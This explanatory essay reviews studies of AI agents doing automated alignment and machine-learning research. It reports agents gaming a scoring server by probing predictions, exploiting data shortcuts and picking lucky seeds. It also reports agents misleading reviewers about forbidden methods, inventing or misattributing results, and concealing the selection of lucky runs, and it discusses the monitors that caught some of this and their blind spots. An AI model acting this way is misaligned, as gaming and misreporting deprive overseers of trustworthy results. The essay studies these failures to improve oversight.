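The agents never saw the correct answers to the test. They sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR score. They still found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem.

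Some agents exploited shortcuts in the data. On the maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On the coding task, agents worked out which language model had written each solution and which models' solutions tended to be correct. They also ran the code against their own tests, which revealed the label directly.

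Other methods exploited the server. An agent could change a single prediction, see whether the score went up, and so learn the right answer for that example. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of. One agent trained the same model with many random seeds (arbitrary starting numbers that make each run slightly different), kept the run that happened to score highest, and used it to train the next generation of models.

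None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, despite substantial effort to prevent hacking. For example, they had balanced correct and incorrect code at every difficulty level so that a model couldn't guess correctness from difficulty alone. When they patched the environment, the agents found new hacks. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was very strict, such as ten across hundreds of hours of work. The researchers eventually optimised on the chat task alone, because it was harder to hack, and disqualified the hacked entries they detected. They don't report how many hours this took, but say that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than coming up with them would have.

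An ordinary test on harder problems would have missed some of the hacks, because on maths and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on problems from a different source or level of difficulty. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend trying agents' methods on entirely new datasets. If an agent presents the result of a lucky random seed as the effect of a new training method, the reported score is real, but readers can't tell from it that the agent's account of how it got the score is false.

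### Ten alignment failures

The second study, from August 2026, came closer to the work safety teams do on a model before release. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, one at a time, in small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

In each run, four agents first surveyed the published literature. Five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and its colleagues' results, chose a method, described it in a short paper and wrote a program to carry it out. The method could use almost any training technique and any data the agent was allowed to build, but not benchmark data or answers copied from a stronger model. The program then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor,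 and a separate evaluator scored the result.

The evaluator used three to five public benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, it calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. It then combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, rather than the 53% an ordinary average would give. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

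| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its output | 60% |
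| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

The agents mostly adapted known techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one published approach, in which the target model learns from non-sycophantic answers it generated itself.

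#### Whether the improvements were real

For each failure, the researchers hid one further benchmark from the agents. The method that scored highest on the visible benchmarks beat the untrained model on the hidden one for all ten failures. Selected methods also produced gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Variety in the visible benchmarks seems to have mattered, because methods optimised on only one didn't generalise.

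Chen and colleagues also audited the trained models with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. In conversations of one, three and five turns, the trained model behaved better than the original for almost every combination of failure and conversation length. The audit was the most independent of the tests because the researchers had not used its results to select anything. They had used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit, so that benchmark was no longer a fully independent measure of those methods.

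In an early trial closer to the plan of having each model help align the next, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit of the ten failures, using only about 2,400 training examples. The version that Anthropic released closed 72%. But the agent was optimising for the same kind of audit that the researchers used to compare the two versions, and the unfinished model had already received some alignment training. Chen and colleagues caution that the result doesn't apply to alignment as a whole.

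#### What the design would reveal about a hollow result

The main findings don't depend on the agents' own reports. If an agent claimed to have made a model safer but had barely trained it, the evaluator would return a score near zero. Each agent also had to describe its method before seeing any results and couldn't change the description later, which stopped it from inventing a rationale to fit the score. For every method, a monitor then checked the description directly against the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the description left out something a reader would need to repeat the work.

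The monitor could check only what appeared in the code. An agent might cite five papers it hadn't read properly, or claim to have considered side effects when it hadn't, and still score well. The score also doesn't measure damage to abilities that nobody tested. Some benchmarks use a language model as judge, so a method might gain a little by teaching the target model to sound honest to that judge, although the variety of benchmarks makes this harder. The results depend on the benchmarks, which the researchers accepted only after extensive validation.

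The researchers also searched the agents' records for cheating. One model scanned each record, and Claude Opus 4.8 checked the suspicious cases, confirming cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it built training data to imitate a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one cheating attempt ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported result.

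The eight attempts to mislead the reviewer are the closest to performed diligence, because the agents misdescribed their own methods to get approval. These eight made up 0.5% of all attempts. That figure includes only the cases the monitors caught, and the main monitors were the same model as the agents they checked, so they may have shared some blind spots. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

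#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in technical AI safety. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures. The researchers implemented each idea, trained the model three times with different random seeds and scored the results the same way as those of the agents' methods.

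The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures after an average of 6.4 hours, or about 32 agent-hours with five agents working at once. Three of these wins were easy because no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four failures, the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

The authors don't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because people submitted an idea and never saw its score, whereas agents could try something, read the result and improve it. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and because scores vary by chance, the best of many tends to be partly luck. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, the top score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. The 28 participants also may not represent the strongest researchers, who might have more time and resources at a leading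 company.

In another test, 30 runs that started from human ideas did about as well as 30 in which agents chose their own direction. This is better evidence that agents can manage without human suggestions on this kind of task, since both groups could learn from their scores. People still chose which failures to work on and how to measure them.

### Two questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that no benchmark could settle in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each project had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

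The agents handled all the engineering without human help, apart from one fault in the software that ran them. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The paper that scored 1 was meant to produce an alarm for when a certain kind of model for tabular data becomes less accurate in use. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none beat existing methods, and concluded that no useful signal of this kind existed. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He also found that the alarm the agent recommended closely resembled earlier work and performed much worse on real data than on artificial data.

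The other question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The reviewer, David Africa, objected that the agent had picked its five main traits by hand and used small datasets with little justification. The agent had also measured traits mostly by counting words typical of them, after training the model on text full of those words. A model could score well by picking up the vocabulary without much change in its personality.

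#### What the agents disclosed

The agents mostly disclosed these weaknesses. Both reviewers said the papers dealt adequately with their limitations, and Nguyen called his paper's honesty "commendable". Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent experiments. In five cases, a sub-agent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent, which was told to double-check sub-agents' work, caught all five before the final draft.

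But disclosure didn't make the papers reliable. One paper presented its negative conclusion as a main contribution, even though the agent's own AI reviewer had pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics didn't show that nothing would work. Nguyen's objection was essentially the same. The paper's main text and appendix also described different procedures for the recommended alarm, so Nguyen couldn't tell which one had produced the results. Africa found the other paper so heavily hedged that it was hard to see what the agent had done.

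AI reviewers had rejected nearly every draft, often for the same reasons the human reviewers later gave. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of starting again with a better design, even though they had spent less than half of their $3,000 budgets. These were mostly failures of judgement, close to Wei Dai's worry about models that try hard but aren't good enough at the work.

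The experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the organisers are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, and they acknowledge that this could have affected how they designed the experiment and interpreted the results. A repeat of the tabular-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar weaknesses.

### Papers that don't match the work behind them

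Larger studies have found many more false reports. *MLR-Bench* (2025), which used 201 open-ended machine-learning tasks, found that coding agents often produced invented or invalid experimental results; in one of its tests, they did so in about 80% of cases. The models it tested are now well out of date, so that figure is a poor guide to current agents. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) describes earlier analyses of logs in which agents generated placeholder data after an experiment failed, then reported the results as if the experiment had worked.

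*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents in October 2026. Scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed follow-up studies to 15 of their own papers, mostly in physics, chemistry and related fields, and listed conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents attempted all 15, and a model graded their papers, code and logs against the conditions. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed on integrity, most often because the agent's paper claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the record.

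The integrity test is strict because failing one of about 18 items fails the whole submission. An agent that passed each item 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass the whole test only about 15% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 90% of its items, and four of its 15 submissions passed. GPT-6 Astra was both the grader and one of the agents tested, and it did best, with 11 of 15 submissions passing.

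*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) regraded 30 of the submissions with Claude Opus 5.5, using the same rules. Claude passed twice as many of them as GPT-6 Astra had, so the figure of 114 failures depends a good deal on the grader. Both graders ranked the developers' models in the same order, with OpenAI's first, which makes it less likely that GPT-6 Astra favoured its own family.

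Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions back to the agents' files and labelled them by hand. In about four in five of the unsupported claims, the number did appear in the files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. For example, one paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries in the files, and the closest match was a configuration setting. Submissions almost never failed the criteria designed to catch open cheating, such as values written directly into the code.

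A misattributed number could come from carelessness or from an agent filling a gap with whatever number was available, and the files alone don't show which. Either way, the paper attributes the number to an experiment that didn't produce it. This makes the log comparisons described earlier harder, because a program that only checks whether a reported number appears somewhere in the files would accept 87% to 95% of the misattributed ones. Alfaqeeh's team built a program that also checks whether the surrounding text matches the source. Of the 85 numbers it approved, it was correct on 78, but it could approve only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were also sound.

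The results also give some support to the view that training will correct the fault. Claude Opus 5 passed the integrity test on none of its submissions, while its successor, Opus 5.5, passed on four. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on six and GPT-6 Astra on 11. But even Astra failed on four of the 15, and the agents had the integrity rules in advance.

### How much difference a score makes

| Study | Task | How success was judged | Result |
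|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Training a strong model with a weak teacher | A single score | 0.97, against 0.23 for two researchers |
| Chen and colleagues | Reducing ten alignment failures | Benchmarks and automated audits | Better than the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Two open machine-learning questions | Reviews by the original authors | Both papers rejected |
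| Lee and colleagues | Follow-ups to 15 scientific papers | Scientists' conditions, applied by a model | None of 135 submissions met every condition |

The last three studies all used Claude Opus 4.8, so differences between models don't explain this pattern. Opus 4.8 improved the target models in Chen's study, wrote both rejected papers in Kirgis's, and failed the integrity test on all 15 of its submissions in Lee's.

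But the tasks differed in other ways besides whether they had a score. Chen's agents had to improve on an untrained model, a much lower standard than writing a paper good enough for a leading conference. They also had about 150 attempts at each failure, and only the best one counted. A score makes that kind of selection practical, since no expert could carefully review 150 papers on one question. Kirgis's agents each submitted one paper, so a bad choice early on could ruin the whole project.

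A score also doesn't stop agents from misreporting how they earned it. Selecting lucky runs was a problem in both studies by Anthropic's researchers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a third case, InnovationEval, in which agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they knew about it. Once the evaluator removed the improper selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. When work is scored, a developer can check for lucky runs by rerunning the winning method with new seeds, but there is no equally simple test for an unsound argument.

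Kirgis's and Lee's findings on honesty differ even though both tested Opus 4.8 on work that has no single score, and the difference may come from what each checked. Kirgis and colleagues looked for agents that hid or misrepresented work to make a result more attractive. Lee's grader checked whether every number came from the experiment named in the paper and whether the code matched the description. A paper could pass the first test and fail the second. For example, the paper that described its alarm in two different ways might well have failed Lee's test, although its reviewer praised its honesty.

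### Whether safety research suffers most

Greenblatt's argument that hollow work will harm safety research more than capabilities research assumes that agents do worse where results are hard to check, and that safety research contains more such work. These studies give the first assumption a fair amount of support. They provide much less evidence for the second, because none tested the same agents on comparable questions from both fields.

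Kirgis and colleagues came closest to comparing safety research with ordinary machine learning, largely by accident. Their question about personality traits matters for safety, while the one about tabular data is ordinary machine learning. The agents failed at both, though the paper on personality traits scored slightly higher. Two papers are far too few for a comparison, but their similar faults suggest that the agents failed because the questions were open-ended, not because of the subject. The many integrity failures in Lee's physics and chemistry projects also suggest this.

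The two successful studies show that researchers can sometimes turn a safety problem into one they can score. Weak-to-strong training began as a way of studying how people might supervise AIs more capable than themselves, and progress on that problem is about as hard to judge as any in the field. Wen and colleagues used a version of the problem from a 2023 paper by Burns and others, in which a small model takes the place of the human and researchers can measure progress. Having that measure let agents improve rapidly, but the failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 shows that progress on this version may not carry over even to a larger model, let alone to people supervising more capable AIs.

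Anthropic concedes that it chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" and that alignment research often involves fuzzier problems than capabilities research does. Chen and colleagues think that even where a score exists, alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback is harder to get. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train. But some of the more serious failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and rare ones may take many such runs to observe. Others may have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet. The prediction of slower progress concerns work their agents haven't attempted, and it would hold even if every agent reported its work honestly.
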